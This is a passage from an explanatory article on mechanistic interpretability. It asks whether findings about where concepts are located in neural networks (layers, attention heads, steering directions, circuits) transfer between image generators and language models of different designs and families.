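# Do findings about where concepts are located in a neural network transfer to other models?

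## What does it mean to locate a concept, and what would count as transfer?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good, so developers know how a network learned but not, in any detail, what it learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what networks have learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

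Many studies report where in a model something happens, such as that a language model recalls facts in its middle layers, or that an image generator picks up an artist's style in one layer. Finding which part of a model carries or controls a concept is called localization, and the exact place, such as "attention head 3 in layer 5", is called an address. These findings usually come from one model or a handful, while developers keep training, fine-tuning and replacing their models. Transfer means that a finding or tool made on one model (the source model) still holds or works on another (the target model). Judging transfer requires deciding what it means to locate a concept and how closely the result in the target model must match the original.

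### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). The attention block moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then brings over a weighted mix of information from those tokens' vectors. The MLP works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of the MLP's neurons. It then multiplies these activations by a second matrix.

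Neither component replaces the token's vector; each adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at layer $l$ as

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the token's vector, $a$ the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score for every possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that because every component acts by addition, one can split the final scores into a separate share for each head and each MLP. Localization in language models leans heavily on this.

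### How a prompt reaches an image

Diffusion models, the dominant kind of image generator, start from random noise and remove it over many steps. In the design of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the process runs on a compressed version of the image, and the network that removes the noise is a U-Net: a convolutional network that shrinks its picture stage by stage and then enlarges it again. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which enter the U-Net at its cross-attention layers. There the image supplies the queries $Q$, and the text supplies the keys $K$ and values $V$:

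$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each image patch compares its query with the key of every prompt token, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and receives the average of the tokens' values under those weights. The encoded prompt stays the same throughout. Text therefore enters a U-Net at a small number of cross-attention layers, and it makes sense to ask at which of them the words "in the style of Van Gogh" have their effect.

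Diffusion transformers (DiTs) have since replaced U-Nets as the most popular design, according to *TIDE* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Earlier text-to-image DiTs kept cross-attention, but most of the current leading ones use joint attention, introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024). Text and image tokens have separate weight matrices, but attention runs over both as a single sequence, so information flows both ways and the prompt's vectors change from layer to layer along with the image's. These models have no "cross-attention layer 8", so anyone who wants to apply a U-Net finding about such a layer has to decide first what its counterpart would be.

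### Four things a localization can name

The coarsest localizations identify a layer or a component. The standard way to find one is activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with one from another run and seeing whether the output changes. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the model first runs on "The Louvre is in", and the outputs of its MLPs are saved. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in", with the output of one MLP replaced by the saved version. If the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries some information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Repeating this for every MLP shows which ones carry such information.

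Meng and colleagues use a form called causal tracing, which needs only one prompt. A clean run on "The Space Needle is in downtown" yields "Seattle". In a corrupted run they add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model probably gets the answer wrong. In the last run they keep the noise but restore a single hidden state $h$ to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state on the correct answer $o$ is

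$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{corrupted, } h \text{ restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.6 after the repair, the indirect effect is 0.5 out of a total effect of 0.8. (These figures are made up.)

A localization can also name a direction, a vector in the model's activation space along which a concept varies. The simplest recipe takes two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

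$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations from texts with and without the concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) uses this difference of means in two ways. The dot product $h \cdot w$ serves as a detector, which is high when the concept is present. Adding a multiple of the vector, $h + \alpha w$, pushes the model's output towards the concept, and $w$ is then called a steering vector. A direction can also come from a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the concept from activations. A probe applied to a new model without refitting is called a frozen probe.

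Unlike both of these recipes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require the researcher to pick the concept beforehand. They are meant to deal with superposition, in which models are suspected to represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions, so that concepts overlap and single neurons respond to unrelated things. An SAE converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original as a sum of dictionary vectors, one for each nonzero entry. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries, and the second penalty drives most entries to zero. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the texts on which it is active. They hope that each entry, or latent, matches one feature, meaning a unit of representation that stands for one concept. However, latents are estimates of features, and they depend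 on the SAE as well as on the model.

Finally, a localization can identify a circuit, a set of components that perform a task together. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy example that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the bottom layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the layer above responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". To find such connections in a real model, researchers use path patching, which replaces an activation but lets the change affect only one chosen later component.

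### Reading, changing and editing

People say that a concept "is in" layer 10 on different grounds. One is a successful probe, which shows that the concept can be read from that layer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings, the most important here being that a probe finds correlation. Ferrando and colleagues stress that the information may be present without the model ever using it.

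Patching supports a stronger claim, that changing the activations at a location changes the output. Researchers can test this in two ways. In the Nobel circuit, putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests which parts are sufficient for the answer. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", but restoring the head alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests which parts are necessary, and damage to the head, the neuron or either input word breaks the answer. The two experiments identify different sets of locations for the same circuit, so a comparison between two models means little unless the researchers patched both in the same way, with comparable prompts.

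Patching can also miss some effects. Some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, which makes the usual head look less important than it is. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) mathematically analyzes how components can interact in ways that patching one site at a time cannot detect.

The best place to edit a concept is a separate question from where it can be read. An edit permanently changes the model's weights, and it should alter one fact or style while leaving the rest alone. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that the size of the effect tracing finds at a location predicts little about whether an edit there will succeed. So even if a concept can be read at the same location in another model, that location may not be a useful place to edit.

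### How two models can differ

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Strictly speaking, a finding about one instance describes only that instance.

Some target models descend from the source, meaning they began as a copy of its weights. A later training checkpoint is the same model after more training. A fine-tuned model has had further training for some purpose, such as following instructions or drawing in one style. A compressed model stores the weights less precisely or leaves some of them out.

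Other targets share no weights with the source. The two models may differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. They may differ in size within one family, a series that a developer builds to a common design, or they may come from different families trained on different data. The largest difference is a change of architecture, such as from a U-Net to a diffusion transformer. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion E6 — Cross-Architecture Generalization*, a proposed checklist item for interpretability claims, counts GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium as two sizes of one family, so agreement between them does not establish that a mechanism generalizes across families.

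### Why the number of a head is arbitrary

Whether a concept's address, such as a particular layer and head, transfers between two models depends heavily on whether they share ancestry. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a very small language model, track noun phrases. If someone retrained the model from a new random seed, there would be basically no reason to expect the same two heads to do it.

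The mathematics is short. Write an MLP as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \phi(xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$$

where $\phi$ acts on each number separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which shuffles the entries of a vector. Replace $W_1$ with $W_1P$, $b_1$ with $b_1P$ and $W_2$ with $P^{\top}W_2$. The neurons now stand in a different order. Since $\phi$ treats every entry alike, shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it, and then $P^{\top}$ undoes the shuffle. The output is exactly what it was. Attention heads are simpler still: the block adds up their outputs, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 equivalent orderings. Training starts every head from the same kind of random numbers, so nothing favours one ordering over another. If one head in a given layer does a certain job in each of two separately trained models, the numbers should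 match about one time in twelve.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders the units of one network to line up with those of another so that the two can be merged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the full list of changes like this that leave a transformer's function the same. One of them is rotating the entire residual stream, which is possible after adjusting the normalization steps, provided that every matrix that takes input from the stream or adds to it rotates to match. The rotation changes the directions in the stream but not the function the model computes. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, calls models that compute the same function in rotated coordinates polymorphic. Neurons can be reordered but not rotated, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

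The argument has two limits. First, layers come in a fixed order, each working on the output of earlier ones, so a layer's number carries information that a head's number does not. Second, a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's numbering and coordinates, so head 3 in the parent is also head 3 in the fine-tuned model, though further training may change what it does.

### Five levels of transfer

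Consider an invented case. Researchers study sarcasm in a 12-layer language model with 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Patching picks out head 3 in layer 6. A difference of means at layer 6 gives a direction $v$ that makes the model's text sarcastic when they add it. They then turn to a separately trained model with 24 layers and, conveniently, the same number of heads and the same vector length. From the strongest to the weakest, these are the results they might get:

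1. Same address. Head 3 in layer 6 controls sarcasm in the target as well.
2. Same relative depth or component type. Relative depth is a layer's position as a fraction of the total, so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 12 of 24. The researchers find that an attention head in layer 12 does the job, but it is head 10.
3. Same direction or feature, unchanged. They add $v$ to the target at layer 12 exactly as it came from the source, and the text turns sarcastic.
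4. Same direction or feature after a learned map. Adding $v$ as it stands has no effect. The researchers run both models on the same few thousand ordinary sentences, fit a matrix $M$ that predicts the target's activations from the source's, and add $vM$ instead. That works.
5. Only the search method works again. The mapped direction fails too. They collect sarcastic and literal sentences, compute a fresh difference of means at every layer of the target, and find a usable direction at layer 19.

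The ranking is rough. Levels 1 and 2 concern places and levels 3 and 4 concern vectors, and models can match in one without matching in the other. For example, a mapped direction might work well even though patching finds the decisive head at another depth. If two models differ in depth, an exact layer match rules out a match in relative depth, since layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model but a quarter of the way through a 24-layer one. Level 3 is impossible when the two vectors differ in length, which is common between models of different sizes. For circuits, Trott counts it as a separate form of correspondence if components connect in the same way, wherever they sit.

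In practice, the levels differ in how much work remains when a new model arrives. At level 3, a safety team could reuse an existing probe immediately. At level 4, the team needs access to the new model's activations and some paired text, but no new examples of the concept. At level 5, the team has to start over, using a known method.

Each level also needs its own chance baseline. Under the Mechanistic Validity criterion, researchers should state that baseline and how they decide that two components match. For a head number within a layer, chance is one in twelve here. For a finding as loose as "in the middle third of the layers", it is one in three, so a match is weaker evidence of transfer. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so a modest similarity can be far above chance and still be too low for steering to work. A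 learned map needs a stricter check, because if the sentences used to fit it include sarcasm, the concept may reach the target through those sentences. Fitting the map on text without the concept guards against that.

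## Do image generators of different designs keep styles, objects and facts in the same layers?

Early work on where image generators hold concepts used causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues developed for language models. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied it to early Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. Stable Diffusion pairs a U-Net with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The team added noise to the words that mattered in a prompt, such as "Van Gogh", then restored a single layer's clean activations at every denoising step to see which layer could bring the style back. They measured this with the CLIP score, which uses CLIP to rate how well an image fits a caption.

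In the U-Net, many layers could bring a concept back. They were densest in the half that enlarges the picture, and they varied with the kind of concept. Restoring the first self-attention layer revived style but not objects, colours or actions, while a cross-attention layer in the middle of the network revived only actions. Cross-attention layers as a group mattered little, which is odd, since the prompt enters through them. The text encoder gave a much simpler result. In its twelve blocks, only the first self-attention layer restored the concept, at the last token of the subject, and it did so for all four kinds. (In language models, tracing usually points to MLPs in the middle layers.)

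The single text-encoder site does not appear in all text-to-image models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. They found the same site in Stable Diffusion 2.1 (SD-v2-1), but not in SDXL, a larger successor with two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which encodes its prompts with the language model T5. They conclude that the site appears only in models whose sole text encoder is CLIP. In the U-Net, causal layers were dense in the Stable Diffusion variants and made up only about 5% of the layers in SDXL, while no layer in DeepFloyd had a strong effect. All of these models have U-Nets, so changing the text encoder was enough to lose a localization, even without a move to transformers.

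### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Since tracing gave no usable site in the newer models, Basu and colleagues built a second method, LocoGen. Tracing damages the prompt everywhere and tests which single layer can repair the image. LocoGen leaves the prompt intact almost everywhere and tests which few layers have to lose the concept for it to vanish. It considers only cross-attention layers, and it works because a U-Net gives each of them the same encoded prompt. To locate an artist's style, it goes through these steps:

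1. Write $N$ pairs of prompts, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and "a house in the style of a painting".
2. Choose a window of $m$ neighbouring cross-attention layers. Give these layers the encoding of the second prompt, and give all other layers the encoding of the first.
3. Generate an image and compute its CLIP score against the first prompt. A low score means that the style is gone.
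4. Slide the window along all $M$ cross-attention layers and keep the position with the lowest average score.
5. Repeat with other values of $m$, and settle on the smallest window that gets the score below a set threshold.

If $T_i$ is the $i$-th original prompt and $I_i^{(j)}$ the image generated when the window starts at layer $j$, step 4 picks

$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{CLIPScore}\left(T_i, I_i^{(j)}\right)$$

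The method is the same for objects, with "a dog" replacing "Snoopy" in the second prompt. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, the second prompt names the right person, and the best window is the one whose images score highest for matching that prompt.

These are the sites that LocoGen found:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Concept | First layer of window | Relative depth | Window size |
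|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-v1-5 | 16 | style | 8 | 0.50 | 2 |
| | | objects, facts | 6 | 0.38 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | style | 8 | 0.50 | 2 |
| | | objects, facts | 6 | 0.38 | 2 |
| SD-v2-1 | 16 | style | 8 | 0.50 | 2 or 3 |
| | | objects | 8 | 0.50 | 3 |
| | | facts | 7 | 0.44 | 3 |
| SDXL | 70 | style, facts | 45 | 0.64 | 3 or 5 |
| | | objects | 15 | 0.21 | 5 |
| DeepFloyd | 22 | "British Monarch" | 6 | 0.27 | 3 |
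| | | "President of the United States" | 12 | 0.55 | 3 |
| | | Van Gogh's style | 12 | 0.55 | 3 |
| | | Monet's style | 16 | 0.73 | 3 |

Relative depth here is the number of the window's first layer divided by the number of cross-attention layers. Where the table gives two window sizes, the paper's text, figure caption and appendix differ on the size but give the same first layer.

OpenJourney is a version of SD-v1-5 fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, and its sites match those of SD-v1-5 exactly. A two-layer window can start at 15 positions in a 16-layer model, so if all were equally likely, two unrelated models would agree on both sites about once in 225 tries. This is the strongest level of transfer, where the sites are in the same layers. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sites depend more on the architecture than on the training or fine-tuning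 data. The comparison doesn't establish that, because OpenJourney also started from SD-v1-5's weights, and fine-tuning could have left the concepts where they already were.

SD-v2-1 is a better test of architecture, since it has a similar U-Net but a different text encoder and its own training. Style stays at layer 8, facts move by one layer and objects by two. The U-Net in both models has six cross-attention layers in the shrinking half, one in the middle and nine in the enlarging half, so these layers are all near its narrowest point. A similar architecture seems to preserve the approximate location but not the exact layer. Basu and colleagues suspect that the text encoder caused the shifts, but separate training could also have caused them.

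Relative depth carries over badly to SDXL. The smaller models' figure of 0.50 for style points to layer 35, which is ten layers too early. Their figure of 0.38 for objects points to about layer 26, but the window starts at layer 15. The windows are three to five layers long, so both predictions miss them entirely. The order of the concepts holds up a little better, because objects never come after style in the first four models. Facts have no fixed place in that order, since they share a site with objects in SD-v1-5 and with style in SDXL.

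In DeepFloyd, where a style or fact is located depends on the prompt. The windows for two painters' styles are four layers apart, and those for two facts about heads of state are six layers apart. The model therefore has no single "style layer" to compare with layer 8 of SD-v1-5. A location found with one prompt doesn't hold for other prompts in DeepFloyd, so it can't hold for other models.

To measure how much of a concept these windows control, Basu and colleagues had five people rate 132 pairs of images, with and without the swap, for the four models other than DeepFloyd. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (full change), 92.58% of ratings were above 1, but that includes slight changes. The share of ratings of 4 or 5 was 86.67% for facts, 62.22% for objects and 37.50% for style. By model, this share was highest in OpenJourney (62.42%) and SD-v1-5 (57.58%), and lower in SDXL (49.70%) and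 SD-v2-1 (43.03%). This may be partly because the team tuned the window size on SD-v1-5 and then searched nearby values for the other models. Given the style ratings, "style is at layer 8" means that the layer noticeably affects the style, but much of the style often remains without it.

### Where a generator spells words

Text in an image is easier to score than style because software can read it. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) searched for the layers that determine which words appear in an image. They studied SDXL, DeepFloyd and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), whose denoising network is a transformer with joint attention.

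LocoGen's swap doesn't work on SD3 because joint attention changes the prompt's vectors at every layer, so a freshly encoded prompt would be the wrong kind of input by layer 10. Staniszewski and colleagues therefore used activation patching. To turn a sign that says "OPEN" into one that says "CLOSED", they would run the model on the "CLOSED" prompt and save the keys and values that each attention layer computes from the text. They would then run it on the "OPEN" prompt and replace one layer's text keys and values with the saved ones. If the sign now reads "CLOSED", that layer controls the wording.

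In a U-Net, this is equivalent to LocoGen's swap, because the text keys and values depend only on the encoded prompt. In SD3, the saved keys and values may also contain information about the image the model was generating at the time. So the search is as similar across the two designs as it can be, but not quite identical.

Using 200 prompts for the search, the team found very small sites:

| Model | Denoising network | Text encoder | Layers for rendered text | Relative depth | Share of parameters |
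|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | U-Net | two CLIP-type encoders | 55, 56 and 57 of 70 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd | U-Net | T5 | 17 of 22 | 0.77 | 0.21% |
| SD3 | transformer | CLIP and T5 | 10 of 24 | 0.42 | 0.23% |

These layers are specialized for the wording in the image. When the replacement prompt also described a different background, the wording changed but the background mostly stayed the same. In SDXL, swapping three layers changed the wording almost as well as swapping all 70. The match between the characters in the image and the new word, measured as an F1 score where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.19 with no swap to 0.32 with three layers and 0.34 with all 70. Even the highest score is low because SDXL spells badly. Swapping all 70 layers also changed the rest of the picture far more than swapping three did.

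In DeepFloyd, the location of styles and facts varies from prompt to prompt, but a single layer responds strongly when the concept is the wording of a sign. How well a concept localizes therefore depends on the concept as well as the model. The relative depth is also nearly the same in the two U-Nets, despite their very different text encoders, but far from both in the transformer. This comparison is the clearest evidence in this area for an effect of architecture, but it covers three models, only one of which is a transformer.

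### Ranking the blocks of a diffusion transformer

Trying every window takes a long time in a large model. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) instead ranked the blocks of three transformers by how much the words for a concept contribute to the image at each block. Two of them, PixArt-α and SANA, use separate cross-attention. PixArt-α encodes prompts with T5, and SANA encodes them with a small language model. The third, FLUX, uses joint attention.

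The quantity they rank by is called attention contribution. For text token $j$ and image token $i$ in one block, it is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\| \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, \mathbf{v}^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \right\|_2$$

Here $\text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that image token $i$ gives to text token $j$ in head $h$, $\mathbf{v}^{h}_{j}$ is the text token's value vector, and $W^{h}_{o}$ is the matrix that converts the head's output before the block adds it to the image token. The sum is the vector that the word contributes to that part of the image, and the formula computes its length. This length is more informative than the attention weight alone, because a word can receive a lot of attention and still contribute little if its value vector is short. The team averages the lengths over all image tokens, combines the tokens that name the concept ("Albert", "Einstein"), and averages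 again over prompts and random seeds. It then treats the $K$ blocks with the highest scores as the concept's location.

A high score shows only that much information flows from the word to the image at that block. To test whether the blocks matter, Zarei and colleagues gave the top $K$ blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", and checked whether the concept disappeared from the image. For FLUX, they ran both prompts and copied the text input of the chosen blocks from the neutral run into the original run. They tested six categories: 1,108 artists' styles, 31 copyrighted characters, 50 kinds of unsafe content, 30 celebrities, 20 landmarks and 40 animals.

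The three models gave three different patterns. In SANA, the same narrow set of blocks was selected repeatedly. In PixArt-α, the selections were spread more widely, though some blocks still dominated. The researchers always selected the top 40% of a model's blocks for each concept, so every concept occupied the same share. "Concentrated" therefore means that different concepts tended to share the same blocks, and "diffuse" means that they tended to occupy different ones. A safety team could guess the location of a new concept fairly well in SANA, and less well in PixArt-α.

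Zarei and colleagues measured how many blocks each concept needs by raising $K$ until the concept was gone. In FLUX, neutral prompts in two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals required many more. The number for styles varied by artist. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four were enough to remove about 80% of the artists' styles, but Picasso's usually took six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve. The team grouped artists by the number of blocks they needed and asked GPT-4o whether those in each group had anything in common. It answered that abstract, simple styles needed few blocks and detailed, textured ones needed many. This is plausible but weakly supported, because nobody rated the styles independently of the groups.

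Unless researchers comparing two models test the same artists in both, they may mistake a difference between artists for one between architectures. PixArt-α spreads Van Gogh's style over almost half its blocks but needs very few for Patrick Caulfield's flat, simple pictures, so whether style appears spread out or tightly localized depends on which artist a study tests.

Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a brute-force search of PixArt-α, which tried all 28 windows of six neighbouring blocks, much as LocoGen does. The best window lowered a style similarity score by 0.0812 and the CLIP score by 0.0232, while the six top-ranked blocks lowered them by 0.0700 and 0.0194. The ranking achieves about 85% of the effect with roughly one twenty-eighth of the computation. It did worse even though it could use any six blocks, while the search could use only neighbouring ones, so the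 blocks where most information flows in are evidently not quite the ones that matter most. The comparison covers only the size of the effect and doesn't show whether the two methods selected the same blocks.

### Video and autoregressive generators

In some newer generators, a layer number alone doesn't fully specify where a concept is located. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) study models that first predict a tiny, coarse version of the whole image and then add detail at one scale after another, running the same layers at each scale. They computed a version of attention contribution for every combination of layer, scale and position in the image, and then tested how much each of the three helped to locate a concept.

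For the test, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned one such model, Infinity-8B, to stop it from producing nudity, changing only the sites they had found. The original model produced 211 detections on a standard set of risky prompts. Choosing sites by layer alone cut that to 96, and by scale alone to 159. Using both cut it to 75, with less damage to other images. They call layer-wise methods from diffusion models highly suboptimal here, which is harsher than their results support, since choosing by layer alone achieved most of the reduction. It does ignore timing, though, and 94.7% of the concept signal they target falls within the first two scales, which are the coarsest.

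It's unclear whether motion enters a video model in the same way as objects and styles do. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this on Wan2.1, a video diffusion transformer with 30 blocks, by blanking out the prompt's verb in the cross-attention of every block and scoring how much of the motion remains. "Push" and "bite" weakened strongly, by 1.53 and 1.07 points, and "kick", "headbutt" and "slap" weakened less. The score for "punch" rose by 0.10. No choice of cross-attention layers could have located "punch" by its verb, since removing the verb from all of them didn't weaken the motion. The other words in the prompt may be enough to suggest a punch, or the motion may come through another channel, such as the encoding of frame order.

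Other studies of video models examine individual attention heads or whole layers. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) separates heads that compare patches within a frame from heads that compare frames, and finds that the latter track motion better. Because head numbers are arbitrary, this type of head is more likely to recur in another model than any particular head. *Demystifying Video Reasoning* (2026) swaps internal states between runs of a video transformer that solves visual puzzles, and finds that certain middle layers, layer 21 in its example, strongly affect the outcome.

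### What can be put down to architecture?

A model's architecture determines where a concept could be located. Halfway through a U-Net, cross-attention operates on the image at its lowest resolution. FLUX, as *MMDiff* (2026) describes it, keeps 1,024 image tokens of the same length from the first block to the last, so its halfway point has no such special role. FLUX also processes text and image in separate streams for its first 19 blocks and in a shared stream for the other 38. Block 12 is at a relative depth of 0.21 counting all the blocks, or 0.63 counting only the first 19. So whether FLUX and a U-Net hold a concept at the same relative depth can depend on which blocks are counted.

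It is harder to show that architecture determines where concepts are located, because the models above also differ in text encoder, training data and size, and different teams measured them in different ways. Size is probably not the main factor in the results on rendered text, though the other differences could still matter. The parameter shares that Staniszewski and colleagues report imply about 2 billion parameters for SD3, 2.6 billion for SDXL and 4.2 billion for DeepFloyd. SDXL is closer in size to SD3, but its site for rendered text matches DeepFloyd's.

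*Seg4Diff* (2025) applies the same method to several transformers to find the layer that ties words to the right regions of the image. It compares the strength of text and image signals at each layer, then blurs the attention from image to text in one layer at a time to see where the image stops matching the prompt. In SD3 this is layer 9, next to the layer that controls rendered text. It is also layer 9 in SD3.5, SD3's successor, though the two may match because they are so closely related. In FLUX the method identifies layers 12 and 17 instead, even though all three models share the same broad design, joint attention.

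Video models show something similar. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) adds noise to one block at a time and measures how much this disrupts the model's handling of physical plausibility. In WAN-1.3B, the first nine blocks are the most sensitive, peaking around blocks 3 to 5, but later blocks still matter. In CogVideoX-2B, sensitivity is sharper in the first few blocks, drops in the middle and partly recovers towards the end. Both models are diffusion transformers and both are most sensitive in their early blocks, but the detailed pattern across blocks differs.

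The difference between SANA and PixArt-α could come from their text encoders as easily as from their architectures. In CLIP's text encoder and the kind of language model that SANA uses, each token can take in information only from earlier tokens. In T5, information flows both ways. The models in which different concepts share sites (the Stable Diffusion variants, SDXL and SANA) all have one-way encoders, while the models in which sites vary with the concept or prompt (DeepFloyd and PixArt-α) both use T5. Each group includes both U-Nets and transformers. The encoder explanation is only a conjecture from a handful of models, and DeepFloyd's single layer for rendered text counts against it, but it fits the results on styles and facts better than a split by architecture does.

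The method of measurement can matter as much as any of these factors. With the same SD-v1-5 weights, causal tracing found style throughout the U-Net, with little sign of it in cross-attention, while LocoGen traced it to two cross-attention layers. The results don't contradict each other, because many layers may be able to restore a style even if it depends on only a few layers where the prompt enters the network. But if one team had used causal tracing on a U-Net and another had used LocoGen on a different model, their different results would have looked like a difference between the models.

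Testing one block at a time would also miss a concept that several middle blocks of a deep transformer share. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that even mildly disturbing the first block makes the image drift from the prompt, and later blocks can't correct this. Any single middle block can be skipped with little effect, but skipping all of them makes the image match the prompt much less closely. A model with many redundant blocks could therefore seem to hold its concepts in different places from a smaller model, even if both process them in much the same way.

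To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train a U-Net and a transformer on the same images with the same text encoder, repeat each training from several random seeds, and patch all of the resulting models with the same prompts. The repeats would show how much the layer that holds a style or an object varies between copies of the same design. Without them, nobody can tell whether the difference between layer 17 of DeepFloyd and layer 10 of SD3 is large.

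## Do language models of different families recall facts from the same components?

The best-known localization result in language models comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer transformer from OpenAI. They found that factual recall depended most on MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. They proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has learned about it to the residual stream. In their account, attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Many methods for editing facts target these MLPs, so it matters whether the finding holds outside the GPT family.

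### How the tracing works

Two tests support the role of the MLPs. Suppose that a model completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Warsaw", and that researchers measure these probabilities (all invented):

| Run | Probability of "Warsaw" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | |
| Corrupted, MLP outputs restored at "Curie" | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Corrupted, attention outputs restored at "Curie" | 0.11 | 0.06 |
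| Corrupted, whole hidden state restored at layer 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| The same, with later MLPs held at their corrupted outputs | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| The same, with later attention held at its corrupted outputs | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The first four runs use ordinary causal tracing on a few layers at once. Restoring the MLPs recovers far more of the lost probability than restoring attention does. The last three runs test severing, which stops later MLPs or attention from changing in response to the restoration. Restoring the whole hidden state has an effect of 0.50. Severing the later MLPs reduces that effect by 90%, while severing later attention reduces it by only 10%, so the restored information works mainly through the MLPs.

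In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Severing the MLPs also removed the effect of restoring the lowest layers, while severing attention had no comparable effect.

Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and for many of them, the effects were strongest in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that editing methods usually target. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also points out that many individual traces don't show the split between MLPs and attention.

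The method partly determines the token position. In a model that reads from left to right, noise on the subject can't affect earlier tokens, so restoring those tokens can't change anything. The last subject token is also the first place where the whole name is available. Two such models could easily share this position even if they recalled facts in different ways, so a shared component is more informative than a shared position.

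### Seventeen transformers

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated both tests on 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. For each model, they used 100 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues, and included only facts that the model got right. The noise was three times the standard deviation of the subjects' embeddings.

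To choose which layers to sever, they calculated the Gini coefficient of the effects across layers. This is a measure of inequality, which is zero if every layer contributes equally and close to one if a single layer contributes almost everything. In the two Qwen-based models that they present in most detail, the effect of attention was concentrated in the fourth layer. The table gives the results for their four main models, with severing shown as the drop in indirect effect after they cut the most important layers:

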